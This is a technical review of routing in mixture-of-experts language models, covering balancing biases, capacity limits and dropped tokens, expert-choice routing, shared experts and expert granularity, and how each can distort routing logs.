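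These figures also bear on their suggestion that reassigned code tokens overwrote what the experts had learned. After the cold start, the bias-balanced model was worse than the unbalanced one on the earlier data only while the bias was applied, so the extra damage seems to have come from sending tokens to unsuitable experts at test time rather than from lost knowledge. After the warm start, removing the bias recovered 0.15 of the 0.21 difference, so the remaining 0.06 may be real forgetting. With twice as much training on code, the cold-start gap grew to 0.65. Overwriting may matter more in that longer run, but they did not report its perplexity without the bias.

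### Recording both readings

Researchers studying a bias-balanced model should record its routing with and without the bias and say which version each result describes. Routing with the bias shows which experts ran, so it is the right version for studying what an expert processes or the effect of removing it. Routing without the bias ranks experts by gate score alone, which is closer to how the router has learned to match tokens to experts.

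There are two ways to measure routing without the bias, and they can give different results. Hou and Yurtsever set the bias to zero in every layer and reran the model. This changes which experts run, so later layers receive different hidden states. The alternative is to run the model normally, save all N gate scores before the layer adds the bias, and work out which K experts would have been selected without it. This keeps every layer's input the same as in the deployed model and is better suited to studying a particular layer's router. A log of only the selected experts and their output weights is not enough, because it omits the other experts' scores.

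Reporting how many selections differ between the two readings also helps. Judging by the probe, the difference in domain specialisation will be small if the developer tuned the biases on a broad mixture, and larger if the developer kept updating them during training on a narrow corpus.

If a domain pattern appears only with the bias applied, it is a measurement artefact in the sense used here, even though it affects which experts run. If it appears only without the bias, the router distinguishes the domains but balancing hides this in the log. If it appears both with and without the bias, it doesn't depend on the bias at selection time, but it may still be a training artefact, because the router and its experts learned from tokens that the bias helped to assign.

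## Capacity limits, dropped tokens and restricted expert groups

Balancing losses and biases encourage an even load but can't guarantee one in every batch. Some recipes therefore add hard limits on how many tokens an expert may process, or on which experts a token may reach. The layer applies these limits after the router scores the experts, so the experts that run can differ from those with the highest scores.

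### Counting before and after the limit

For a batch of T tokens, the capacity of each expert is

$$C = \gamma\,\frac{TK}{N}$$

where γ is the capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts, K = 1 and a factor of 1.25, an equal share is 128 tokens and each expert has 160 places. If the router picks one expert for 300 tokens, that expert processes 160 of them and the layer drops the other 140.

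A count of the router's choices gives this expert 300 tokens and a MaxVio of 1.34. A count of the tokens it processed gives 160 and a MaxVio of 0.25. The second number would be the same if the router had picked the expert for all 1,024 tokens, because a count made after dropping can never show a MaxVio above γ − 1. (This holds when one calculates the equal share from all 1,024 tokens. If no other expert overflowed and one counts only the 884 processed tokens, MaxVio is 0.45.)

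The limit also reduces differences between domains. If the whole batch is Python, no expert can process more than 15.6% of it, even if the router picks one expert for 29% of the tokens.

Fedus and colleagues needed a limit because their TPU chips require arrays of a fixed size. Each expert gets an array with C rows, and tokens beyond C are dropped. They calculated capacity separately for each processor core, so whether a token fits depends on a small local batch. Dropping affects training differently from a narrow balancing window because a dropped token never passes through the expert, so the next-token objective produces no gradient for that choice. In their code the balancing loss counts load before dropping, so in the example it would still respond to 300 tokens. Dropping mainly restricts which tokens an overloaded expert learns from.

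Lowering the capacity factor had little effect on prediction quality. In models with 128 experts, log perplexity after 100,000 steps was 1.554 with a factor of 2.0, 1.553 with 1.25 and 1.561 with 1.0. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped, regardless of the number of experts.

Other experiments dropped tokens much more often. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), a study of image models, reports that dropping increased with the number of experts and that up to about 25% of tokens reached no expert. Chance alone would produce such a trend. With 128 experts instead of eight, each expert's equal share in the example falls from 128 tokens to 8, and its capacity from 160 to 10. With random routing, about 5% of tokens would then overflow, compared with almost none for eight experts. Larger batches reduce this effect.

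### What happens to surplus tokens

The layer needs a rule for handling surplus tokens, and each rule distorts a log of the experts that ran in its own way:

| Rule | The 140 surplus tokens in the example | Distortion in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | The last 140 skip the expert | The expert seems to prefer early tokens |
| Random | A random 140 skip it | The count shrinks, but the mix of tokens stays about the same |
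| Gate score | The 140 with the lowest scores skip it | The expert seems more selective than the router is |
| Second choice | All 140 go to other experts with room | Other experts seem to attract tokens that they received as overflow |

Dropping the tokens with the lowest gate scores can make an expert look more specialised than the router's choices for it. Suppose the 300 tokens are 160 code tokens with high scores and 140 prose tokens with lower ones. If all the prose tokens are dropped, only code will appear in the log of what the expert processed, although almost half of the tokens the router assigned to it were prose.

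Unlike order of arrival, ranking by score also lets later tokens affect earlier ones, since a high-scoring token near the end of a sequence can displace one near the beginning.

Fedus and colleagues tried sending surplus tokens to the expert with the second-highest gate score, and repeating the step until almost every token was assigned to an expert. They expected this to improve performance but found no benefit. They suspect that performance suffers when a token goes to an expert other than the one the network has learned to associate with it.

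### Why later tokens lose their experts

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examined what a capacity limit does over a long sequence. OpenMoE is an early family of open models whose main versions have 32 experts per layer and activate two for each token.

Suppose the 1,024 tokens in the example form one sequence, and the 300 tokens for the busy expert are spread evenly through it. If the expert accepts tokens in order of arrival, it fills its last place at about token 546 and processes nothing after that. In a log of which experts ran, it therefore appears to specialise in the first half of a text.

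On two general training corpora, RedPajama and The Stack, the model dropped only a small proportion of tokens, even after position 1,500 in a sequence. On multilingual text and on instructions, it dropped a large proportion of the later tokens. Xue and colleagues, who show the rates only in graphs, think routing settles early in training, when the balancing loss evens out the load on the pretraining mixture, so text of another kind overloads some experts. Fine-tuning on conversations made no significant difference.

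Later tokens also lost their experts more often than earlier ones when a capacity limit was added to Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, which were trained without dropping tokens. An uneven load and a rule that serves earlier tokens first are therefore enough to produce the position effect, so it isn't specific to OpenMoE's weights.

The evidence that dropping harmed the finished model is weaker. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, OpenMoE's chat model scored 4.69 on the first turn and 3.26 on the second. Xue and colleagues think dropping probably caused the decline. But TinyLLaMA, a dense model with no experts to overflow, fell further, from 4.08 to 2.54. OpenLLaMA-3B, also dense, fell only from 4.36 to 3.62.

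Xue and colleagues claim that routing mostly follows token identity, but they also report that some experts favour particular positions in the sequence. A capacity limit could produce part of this positional pattern if they counted each expert's tokens after some had been dropped.

Whether a token is dropped sometimes depends on its position in the batch. Fedus and colleagues' code lines up all the sequences on a core and assigns places in each expert in that order. When there are several sequences, a token at the start of the last one is more likely to be dropped than a token at the end of the first.

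### Expert-choice routing

Expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, reverses the selection. Each expert takes the C tokens with the highest gate scores for it. The table shows four tokens and two experts with two places each:

| Token | Gate score, expert 1 | Gate score, expert 2 | Processed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | expert 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | expert 1 |
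| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | expert 2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | expert 2 |

All four tokens have a higher score for expert 1, but C and D go to expert 2. If a token with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 replaces A, then B and C go to expert 1, and the new token and D go to expert 2. C moves to expert 1 although its own scores are the same.

The load is equal by construction, so a MaxVio of zero gives no information about the router. Comparing domains is also harder, because every expert fills all its places whether a batch contains only Python or only poetry, and both batches give the same flat profile. Expert frequencies can reveal domain experts only if the batches mix domains, and the frequencies then depend on the mixture.

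With more than two experts, several may take the same token while none takes another. The number of experts that process a token may therefore be worth studying, but it also depends on which other tokens in the batch compete for those experts. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* reports experiments in which expert choice left more tokens unprocessed than ordinary routing but still performed better, so skipping a token isn't always harmful.

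Li and colleagues decided against expert choice for their language models partly because it leaks information, since later tokens help decide how the layer processes earlier ones. When a model generates text, those later tokens don't exist yet. According to Li, expert choice did not replace ordinary top-K routing in language models because a batch-wide allocation is difficult to fit to token-by-token generation.

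### Dropless training

Dropless implementations use block-sparse matrix multiplication, which lets each expert process however many blocks of tokens are routed to it. This removes the position effect, the competition for places and the ceiling on measured load. In a trained model, a token's experts then depend only on its own hidden state and on settings that are the same for every token, such as a balancing bias. Rounding errors can still change which experts are chosen when a token's router scores are very close to the cut-off.

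Li and colleagues found that dropless training performed as well as or better than training that allows drops at every model size they tested. The two performed about the same with 256 to 1,024 experts. They suggest that a lower average load per expert makes drops rarer, but by the chance calculation above, it should make them more common. Another possible explanation is that their models with 1,024 experts use at least eight per token, so losing one matters less. They compared only prediction quality, so their results don't show whether training with drops changes what experts specialise in.

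Dropless training leaves the load uneven, so busy experts are still slow and balancing still shapes the router. Xue and colleagues note that dropless methods work well when several experts share a chip but poorly when each chip holds only one, as in some very large models.

### Limits added to finished models

A model trained without a capacity limit may still run with one. In *Capacity-Aware Inference*, He, Cai and colleagues (2025) imposed limits on models without retraining to speed them up. In one layer of OLMoE, the busiest expert received more than seven times the average load on benchmark questions. The maximum possible for that model is eight times, so more than seven eighths of the tokens used this expert. OLMoE's balancing loss had evened out the load on its training mixture, but evidently not on a narrow set of questions.

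The table gives OLMoE's average score on eight tests, which was 64.0 without a limit:

| Tokens that an overloaded expert keeps | Factor 2.0 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 60.8 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Latest | 60.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Random | 61.3 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Highest gate scores | 64.0 | 63.1 | 61.1 |

Keeping the tokens with the highest gate scores worked best by far. This suggests that gate scores indicate how much a token benefits from an expert. Part of the advantage would exist even if they didn't, because an expert's output gets less weight when its gate score is low, so leaving it out changes the result less.

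He and colleagues point out that the two rules based on order are unstable, because shuffling the sequences in a batch changes which tokens lose their places. They call the score rule stable because it doesn't depend on the order of the sequences. The other tokens in the batch still affect the result, since a token keeps its place only if few enough of them outscore it.

Drop rates from different papers aren't directly comparable because papers count drops differently. He and colleagues dropped 12% of token assignments in the instruction-tuned OLMoE at a capacity factor of 2.0, but a token that loses one of its eight experts still has seven. In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, a token counts as dropped only if it loses all its experts.

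Dropping those 12% lowered the instruction-tuned model's average score from 63.5 to 62.3. Skipping the least-loaded 10% of experts removed only 2% of the assignments but lowered the score to 60.5. A low load is therefore poor evidence that an expert is unimportant.

Some of the methods create new patterns in the log. Expanded Drop, for example, also offers each token to the experts on its own device, which process it if they have spare capacity. The token may end up with more than K experts, and the extra ones depend on which device happened to receive its sequence. Experts on the same device then appear in the log to work together. The method is useful in practice, raising the instruction-tuned OLMoE's score to 63.2, but the added pairings are weak evidence about the router.

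A related version limits the total load on each device instead of the load on each expert, so whether an expert keeps its tokens depends partly on how busy the other experts on that device are. In models that process both images and text, He et al. also tried dropping image tokens first, which preserved performance better than dropping text tokens first. Under that rule, an expert that the router picks equally often for image and text tokens will look like a text expert, because more of its image tokens are dropped.

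Anyone who collects routing data through a serving system, rather than by running the weights directly, should check for such measures. Operators have reason to use them, since dropping tokens at a capacity factor of 1.5 made Mixtral 1.87 times as fast and lowered its average score only from 74.3 to 73.8. According to He and colleagues, DeepSeek instead ran extra copies of DeepSeek-V3's busy experts on several devices. If a log numbers the copies separately, one expert appears as two that process the same kinds of tokens, each with a smaller load.

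### Restricted expert groups

Capacity sets the maximum number of tokens per expert, and restricted groups limit which experts each token can use. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 both used such groups. Li describes how DeepSeek-V2 restricted each token to experts on a small number of devices.

Limiting the devices a token can use can pair experts that the router would not have paired. Suppose experts 1 and 2 are on one device and experts 3 and 4 on another, K is 2, and each token may use only the device with the highest single gate score. If a token's gate scores for experts 1 to 4 are 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, it will use experts 1 and 2 instead of experts 1 and 3, even though expert 2 has the lowest score.

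The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a router with no preferences. Let there be G groups of equal size, and let each token use M of them, with the groups and the experts within them picked at random. Given that a token uses one expert, the probability that it also uses a particular other expert is

$$P_{\text{same}} = \frac{K-1}{MN/G - 1}, \qquad P_{\text{different}} = \frac{M-1}{G-1}\,P_{\text{same}}$$

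for an expert in the same group and in a different group. With 64 experts in eight groups and K = 8, this gives:

| Groups each token may use | Same group | Different group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no restriction) | 11% | 11% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 23% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 47% | 7% | 7.0 |

With a limit of two groups, experts in the same group run together seven times as often as experts in different groups, even though the router has learned nothing. A map of which experts run together would show eight clusters, reflecting where the developer placed the experts, which usually follows their numbering.

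Training can also make the clusters reflect real relationships between experts, because experts in the same group process many of the same tokens and may learn to complement one another. This would be a training artefact, and lifting the restriction afterwards would not remove it.

### Checks on a finished model

Most of these distortions are easy to detect with access to the weights and the inference code, by recording all N gate scores for each token, the K experts that the router's ordinary selection rule picks, and the experts that ran. If a domain pattern appears among the experts that ran but not among those picked, a limit produced it. Reporting the share of assignments that each domain loses is also useful, because a limit that drops 2% of assignments for prose and 30% for code will distort any comparison between them.

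To test for a position effect, one can plot how often the router picks each expert at each position in the sequence, and how often that expert runs there. If only the second curve falls towards the end, dropping is the cause. If both fall, the cause may be the text itself, because introductions and conclusions use different words. Moving the same passage to different positions helps to separate these explanations, although the new context will also change the passage's hidden states somewhat.

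One can test whether tokens compete for experts by running the same sequence alone, with various other sequences, and in a different row of the batch. In a dropless model with ordinary top-K routing, nearly all the expert choices for that sequence should stay the same. If many change, the choice of experts depends partly on the other sequences, and a single batch is not enough to describe how the model routes that text.

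For restricted groups, co-activation should be compared with the ratio (G − 1)/(M − 1) from the calculation above, not with 1. A ratio well above this baseline suggests that something besides the restriction makes the experts in a group activate together. The saved gate scores can also be used to select the top K again without the restriction. If the clusters disappear, they were a measurement artefact. If they remain, they are in the weights, but training with restricted groups may have caused them. Distinguishing that effect from a grouping in the data would require a comparable model trained without the restriction.

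## What always-on shared experts take away from the router

The router doesn't control whether a shared expert is used, so a log of routing decisions leaves it out. A shared expert can still affect the decisions in that log, because the routed experts train alongside it.

### The case for a shared expert

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, made the argument that later designers usually cite. Tokens that go to different experts may still need some of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar. If every expert is a routed one, each has to learn its own copy. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once and leave the routed experts more room for what distinguishes them. (Rajbhandari and colleagues had built a similar layer in 2022 for engineering reasons.)

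Suppose expert i has to compute a part c(u) that all tokens need and a part d_i(u) of its own, and the layer rescales the chosen gate scores to sum to one. Then

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \tilde{s}_i \big( c(u) + d_i(u) \big) = c(u) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \tilde{s}_i\, d_i(u)$$

The left side represents a layer in which all N routed experts store c, and the right side represents a layer with the same output in which only a shared expert stores it. Any such duplication is therefore wasteful, but experiments are needed to show whether routed experts really learn these copies and whether a shared expert would learn c instead.

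### DeepSeek's ablations

Dai and colleagues tested the idea on models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. To keep computation constant, each shared expert replaced one active routed expert. They started with 16 full-size experts and routed each token to two of them. Turning one of the 16 into a shared expert improved results on most benchmarks.

They then cut the experts into 64 smaller ones, with eight active per token, and varied how many of the eight were shared. The prediction loss on the Pile was 1.808 with one shared expert, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four. The largest gap is about 0.5% in perplexity, even though the number of routed experts per token fell from seven to four across the three models. They don't report a model with 64 small experts and no shared one, so their evidence for having a shared expert at all comes from the coarser design.

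In another test, Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert in the finished model and activated one more routed expert for each token. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which raises perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2. They conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack. That seems right for this model, but the replacement was weak. The shared expert's output has full weight, whereas the additional routed expert's output is weighted by its softmax score, which can't exceed one eighth because the expert is only the token's eighth choice. The routed experts had also never trained without the shared expert. The test therefore shows how much the finished model depends on its shared expert, but not whether a model trained without one would predict any worse.

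The DeepSeekMoE paper also tested for redundancy by blocking each token's highest-scoring routed experts and letting the router choose from the rest. As more were blocked, the loss rose faster than in a model with 16 larger experts and the same initial loss, which suggests that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts are harder to replace. But the two models differ in both expert size and the use of a shared expert, and the test doesn't show which of these mattered.

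### OLMoE's result against it

Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model that used four of 32 routed experts with one that used a shared expert and three of 31 routed ones. Both models had the same total parameters, active parameters and computation. They found no reason to adopt the shared expert, and they think the router's lost flexibility offset any benefit. The router can choose 35,960 combinations of four experts from 32, but only 4,495 combinations of three from 31, almost 90% fewer.

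The number of possible expert combinations doesn't explain why the two teams disagree. Fixing one of K active experts leaves K/N of the combinations, where N is the total number of experts, and K/N was one eighth in both teams' experiments. DeepSeek's coarse model improved even though it went from 120 combinations to 15, the same proportional reduction from a much smaller number. An all-routed model could also have used the remaining combinations by sending every token to the same expert, although OLMoE's balancing loss discourages this.

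### Later results

More recent results are also mixed. In *Slicing and Dicing*, shared experts had little effect on prediction loss. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) reports a clearer benefit when a mixture of experts was trained to imitate one layer of Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The imitation left 2.97% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained with 256 routed neurons, and 2.28% with 128 shared and 128 routed neurons. But this task may favour shared experts more than training from scratch does, because the imitated layer processes every token in the same way.

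Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the benefit depends on how many experts are active. They trained models of four sizes with two shared experts and with none, keeping the total number of experts the same, and activated six, eight or ten per token, counting the shared ones. Shared experts helped when few were active, but the advantage shrank or disappeared as the number grew. The table shows how much perplexity fell when they raised it from six to ten:

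| Total parameters | No shared experts | Two shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 2.23 | 0.29 |
| 498M | 1.32 | −0.03 |
| 625M | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| 2.4B | 0.87 | −0.03 |

In models with shared experts, activating more experts helped little, and in two cases perplexity rose slightly. Li, Ma and colleagues think that the shared experts dominate the layer's output, so changing the set of routed experts has little effect and the router has trouble learning which sets are better. To support this, they tried a training method that gives some of the chosen experts almost no weight early on, which leaves fewer combinations to explore. With this method, the models with shared experts did better than those without at every setting. If they are right, the benefit of a shared expert depends partly on how the router is trained. However, the models were small and trained on at most 12.8 billion tokens.

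### What the statistical theory proves

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, give the DeepSeek argument a mathematical form. They treat a layer as a way of predicting an unknown function f₀ by adding the outputs of shared experts to a gated sum of routed ones. For top-K routing, they prove that the average squared error is at most a constant times

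$$\inf_{\theta} \Big\| f_0 - \sum_{\ell} f^{*}_{S,\ell} - \sum_{m} g_m(\theta)\, f^{*}_{R,m} \Big\|^2 + \text{cost of learning the experts} + \text{cost of learning the router}$$

where f*_S and f*_R are the shared and routed experts at their best, g_m is the gate and θ the router's settings. The cost of learning the router grows with the number of routed experts and shrinks with the amount of data. The shared experts matter in the first term. Whatever they predict, the gated sum no longer has to, and He, Yang and colleagues conclude that the routed experts can concentrate on a simpler remainder that varies from one region of the input space to another.

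The proof leaves out some of the hardest features of real training. It takes the experts' progress as given, with each step depending only on earlier data, and covers how well a router can combine them. The procedure for learning the router searches a grid of possible settings instead of using gradient descent. For top-K routing, the proof also assumes that inputs aren't concentrated near the boundaries between experts. The result is an upper limit on the error, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model whose experts and router are trained together will put its common knowledge into the shared expert, or that its router will separate domains more sharply.

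In an earlier paper, *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025) analysed how much data it takes to learn shared and routed experts. They assumed that a model of the same form generated the data and that the learner fits more experts than necessary. Under a softmax gate, their headline result that shared experts need less data holds only for linear experts. For example, if the learner fits three linear routed experts where one would do, their bounds imply that halving the error in the part that depends on the input takes 64 times as much data, compared with 16 times for a shared expert. For experts with a standard nonlinearity, which are closer to those in language models, both kinds need 16 times as much. With DeepSeek-V3's rescaled sigmoid gate, routed experts usually need less data than shared ones. The theory therefore offers little support for the idea that shared experts are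 easier to learn in general.

### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim that a small group of routed experts receives most of the routing weight in every domain, whether or not the model has shared experts. They call this group a standing committee. If shared experts took over the common work, we would expect few such generalists among the routed experts.

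They audited three released models on MMLU, sorting its 57 subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, the humanities, and law and business. For each question, they recorded the experts' gate scores at the last token in every layer, then ranked the experts by their average score in each domain. Candidates for the committee had to be in the top K in more than 80% of the domains. From these they kept the experts with the best trade-offs between high average rank and low variation in rank across domains.

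They measured how much two domains use the same experts by taking the top K experts for each and dividing the number in both sets by the number in either (the Jaccard similarity). They also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 if a few receive nearly all of it. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the Gini coefficient for a layer in which the same K experts share all the weight equally.

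| Model | K of N routed | Shared experts | Jaccard | Gini | 1 − K/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.87 means that two domains typically share more than seven of their top eight experts. The Gini coefficients add little, because they are close to 1 − K/N, the value expected if every domain uses the same K experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few, since Qwen3 has the highest Gini coefficient, but 1 − K/N rises with N anyway.

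The same arithmetic applies to their most quoted figures, the shares of routing weight that committees receive:

| Model and layer | Committee size | Reported share | Share if all K weigh the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
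| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Four experts that fill four of six places will together receive about two thirds of the weight, even if none of them dominates. This doesn't explain why the same experts fill those places in every domain.

The choice of the last token may explain this. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. If these did, the audit compared the routing of one token in nine contexts, and the committee may be a set of experts for the end of a question. This would fit with OLMoE's balancing, since experts can all serve one rare kind of token without having a heavy load overall. There is some evidence that the concentration extends beyond the last token. In He, Cai and colleagues' capacity experiments, one OLMoE expert received most of the tokens in benchmark questions, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found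 nearly identical expert use in deeper layers for unrelated inputs, especially in reasoning models.

Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the audit of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and again found small committees, which received between 12% and 66% of the weight. Their members were mostly different from those of the MMLU committees. In the published lists for 14 layers, only eight of the 28 committee places on web text went to experts also on the same layer's MMLU committee, and six layers had no member in common. Chance alone would produce about one match, so some experts do recur, but "standing" overstates how permanent the groups are.

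Their evidence for what committee members do has a similar weakness. They report that words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" reliably activate committee members, while technical terms spread over many experts. They counted a word as reliable only if it repeatedly activated an expert in at least three domains. Chemical symbols seldom occur in three domains, so the criterion favours function words.

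Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%, and raised the share of unanswered questions from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Of the questions it still answered, the model got at most 19% right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Blocking these experts therefore seems to disrupt how the model answers as well as what it knows. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking random experts or equally busy ones outside the committee.

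Generalist experts do appear in other kinds of model without being built in. In the image classifiers in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), most experts served one or two classes while one or two experts contributed more broadly, although a penalty kept the load balanced. The models in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), which imitate dense layers, sent every token through the same expert. Randomly varying the number of active experts during training stopped this with little loss of accuracy, so a model that develops a generalist doesn't necessarily need one.

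### Two effects that look alike

Adding a shared expert could make the router divide tokens more sharply by domain, which is specialisation in the sense used here. Or it could take over common work from the routed experts without changing how the router divides tokens. Many statistics change in the same direction in both cases.

Suppose a layer has three routed experts and each token uses two of them. Expert 1 processes every token, expert 2 all the code and expert 3 all the prose, and the data is half code and half prose. Half the routing slots go to expert 1 and give no information about the domain, while the other half identify it completely. The mutual information between expert and domain is therefore half of ln 2, or 0.35 nats. If we relabel expert 1 as a shared expert and leave it out of the count, as a log of routed experts would, the mutual information doubles to 0.69 nats, although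 every token still goes through the same two experts as before.

With a real shared expert, the router still has to choose routed experts for commas and articles, so these tokens stay in the log. But the shared expert can take over computing features that all tokens need. Suppose the routed experts' outputs have a common part of length 3, and each also has an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between two experts' outputs is then 0.9. If a shared expert takes over the common part, the similarity falls to zero, and the experts look far more distinct even though their individual parts and the tokens they receive are the same.

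Shared experts can also make routing look less important. When a shared expert supplies most of a layer's output, choosing the wrong routed experts does less damage, even if the router separates domains cleanly.

### The comparison that would separate them

Telling these effects apart requires at least two models, one with S shared experts and K − S active routed ones, the other with K active routed experts and none shared. The total and active parameters, data, balancing method and balancing window should all match, and each design needs several random seeds. The measurements should cover routed experts only. They should also use the whole set of experts chosen for a token, because counting single slots would repeat the error in the relabelling example. The two explanations then make different predictions:

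| Measurement | Sharper specialisation | Relief only |
|---|---|---|
| Expert sets for the same word in code and in prose | differ more | differ about as much as before |
| How well a token's expert set predicts its domain | better | about the same |
| Similarity of routed experts' outputs | may fall | falls |
| Similarity after subtracting the output common to all experts | may fall | about the same |

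A third model with K − S active routed experts and no shared experts would also help show how much routing changes simply because the router makes fewer choices. Its predictions wouldn't be comparable with those of the other two models because it uses less computation.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison in full. Dai and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues both trained suitable pairs of models, but reported the pairs' prediction quality and not which tokens went to which experts. Li, Ma and colleagues came closest, with two 498-million-parameter models. Both had 66 experts with eight active, and in one model two of the eight were shared. Removing a shared expert raised perplexity much more than removing any routed one. Replacing the router with random choices, one layer at a time, did much less harm to the model with shared experts than to the other model in the early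 and middle layers. Its output also varied about a tenth as much as the other model's when experts were drawn at random according to the router's scores.

They also repeated the random-routing test at three points in training. Without shared experts, the damage from random routing grew steadily. With shared experts, it hardly grew between 20% and 50% of training, which they interpret as the router specialising more slowly. The result would be the same if the shared experts carried most of the output, because random routing would then do little harm. These tests measure how much the choice of expert matters to the model, not which tokens the router groups together.

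The variation in output is also harder to interpret because the layers don't rescale the chosen gate scores. Choosing lower-scoring experts therefore shrinks the whole output of a layer without shared experts, but only the routed part of a layer with them. The two models also differed in batch size and in how their experts were spread over GPUs, because the training software couldn't divide 66 routed experts in the same way as 64.

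The random-routing test is still useful for interpreting the routing of a model with shared experts. If choosing experts at random in a layer barely affects predictions, even a clean separation of code from prose in that layer is weak evidence of how the model handles them. A flat pattern is no easier to interpret, because other training choices still affect routing when a model has shared experts. The Qwen team's models had shared experts, and a narrow balancing window still flattened the use of the routed ones.

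## How the number and size of experts change the grouping

The number and size of the routed experts determine how many groups a router can form and how large each group has to be. Routing logs from a layer with 8 large experts will therefore differ from those of a layer with 256 small ones, even if both models learned the same things from their data.

### Cutting experts into smaller ones

Dai and colleagues raise granularity by splitting each expert into m smaller ones. An expert consists of many neurons, each of which takes the hidden state as input and adds something to the output, so splitting an expert means dividing its neurons into m groups. If each token originally used K of N experts, it now uses mK of mN smaller ones, which keeps the amount of computation and the active fraction the same. With m = 4, a layer that uses 2 of 16 experts becomes one that uses 8 of 64.

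Dai and colleagues argue that when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives such varied tokens that it has to store unrelated knowledge in the same parameters. Smaller experts could each hold a narrower piece of that knowledge, and the router could combine the experts that a token needs. In their 16-billion-parameter model, they made experts no smaller than a quarter of the standard size because very small ones run less efficiently on hardware.

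### Possible and used combinations

The usual argument for small experts is that they can form many more combinations:

| Experts | Active per token | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | 120 |
| 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| 64 | 8 | 4,426,165,368 |

A router may use only a few of these combinations. Suppose a designer splits each expert in the first row into eight parts, producing the layer in the last row, and the router always selects all eight parts of one original expert. Together, those parts compute what the original expert did, apart from the gate weights. The layer then groups tokens exactly as before, using only eight of its more than four billion possible combinations.

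The amount of training data also limits how many combinations a model can use, because each token uses only one combination per layer. OLMoE was trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, or about 1,160 for each possible combination. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, which allows about 7 × 10³³ combinations, so no training run could use more than a tiny fraction of them.

Records of which experts run together suggest that real routers favour some combinations. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports how often tokens that use one expert also use another. Most pairs had low scores, but the highest score rose from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18. A router that picked 8 of 64 experts at random would also give every pair a low score, about 0.11, so the few high scores are better evidence of structure than the low ones, which the paper interprets as a sign that the experts are diverse.

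*Expert Race* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, measures how many pairs of experts are in use. It ranks all pairs by how often tokens select both experts, then finds what share of the pairs, starting with the most used, accounts for 95% of these selections. Perfectly even use gives 95%, and the example with eight fixed teams gives about 11%. The measure is less informative about whole sets, because a router with 64 experts could use all 2,016 pairs and still never use most sets of eight.

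### Effects on prediction quality

Dai and colleagues compared layers with 16, 32 and 64 experts of the same total size, and overall benchmark performance improved each time the experts were made smaller. But the comparison also changed the fraction of routed experts that were active, which rose from 6.7% to 11.1%. Each layer had one shared expert, which shrank along with the others, and the router chose 1 of the other 15 experts in the coarsest layer, 3 of 31 in the next and 7 of 63 in the finest.

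Muennighoff and colleagues ran a cleaner test for OLMoE, with no shared expert and one-eighth of the experts active in each setup (1 of 8, 4 of 32 and 8 of 64). After about 130 billion training tokens, moving from 8 experts to 32 smaller ones had improved scores by around 10% on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short texts. Moving from 32 to 64 improved test scores by only 1–2%. The number of possible expert combinations grew about 4,500-fold in the first step and 123,000-fold in the second, so it is a poor guide to how much scores will improve.

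In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li and colleagues suggest another reason the first cut may have helped so much. In their experiments, layers with one active expert did worse than the trend for other layers predicted. They think the router may learn poorly when each token updates only one of its rows. Some of OLMoE's 10% improvement may therefore have come from using more than one expert per token rather than from using smaller experts.

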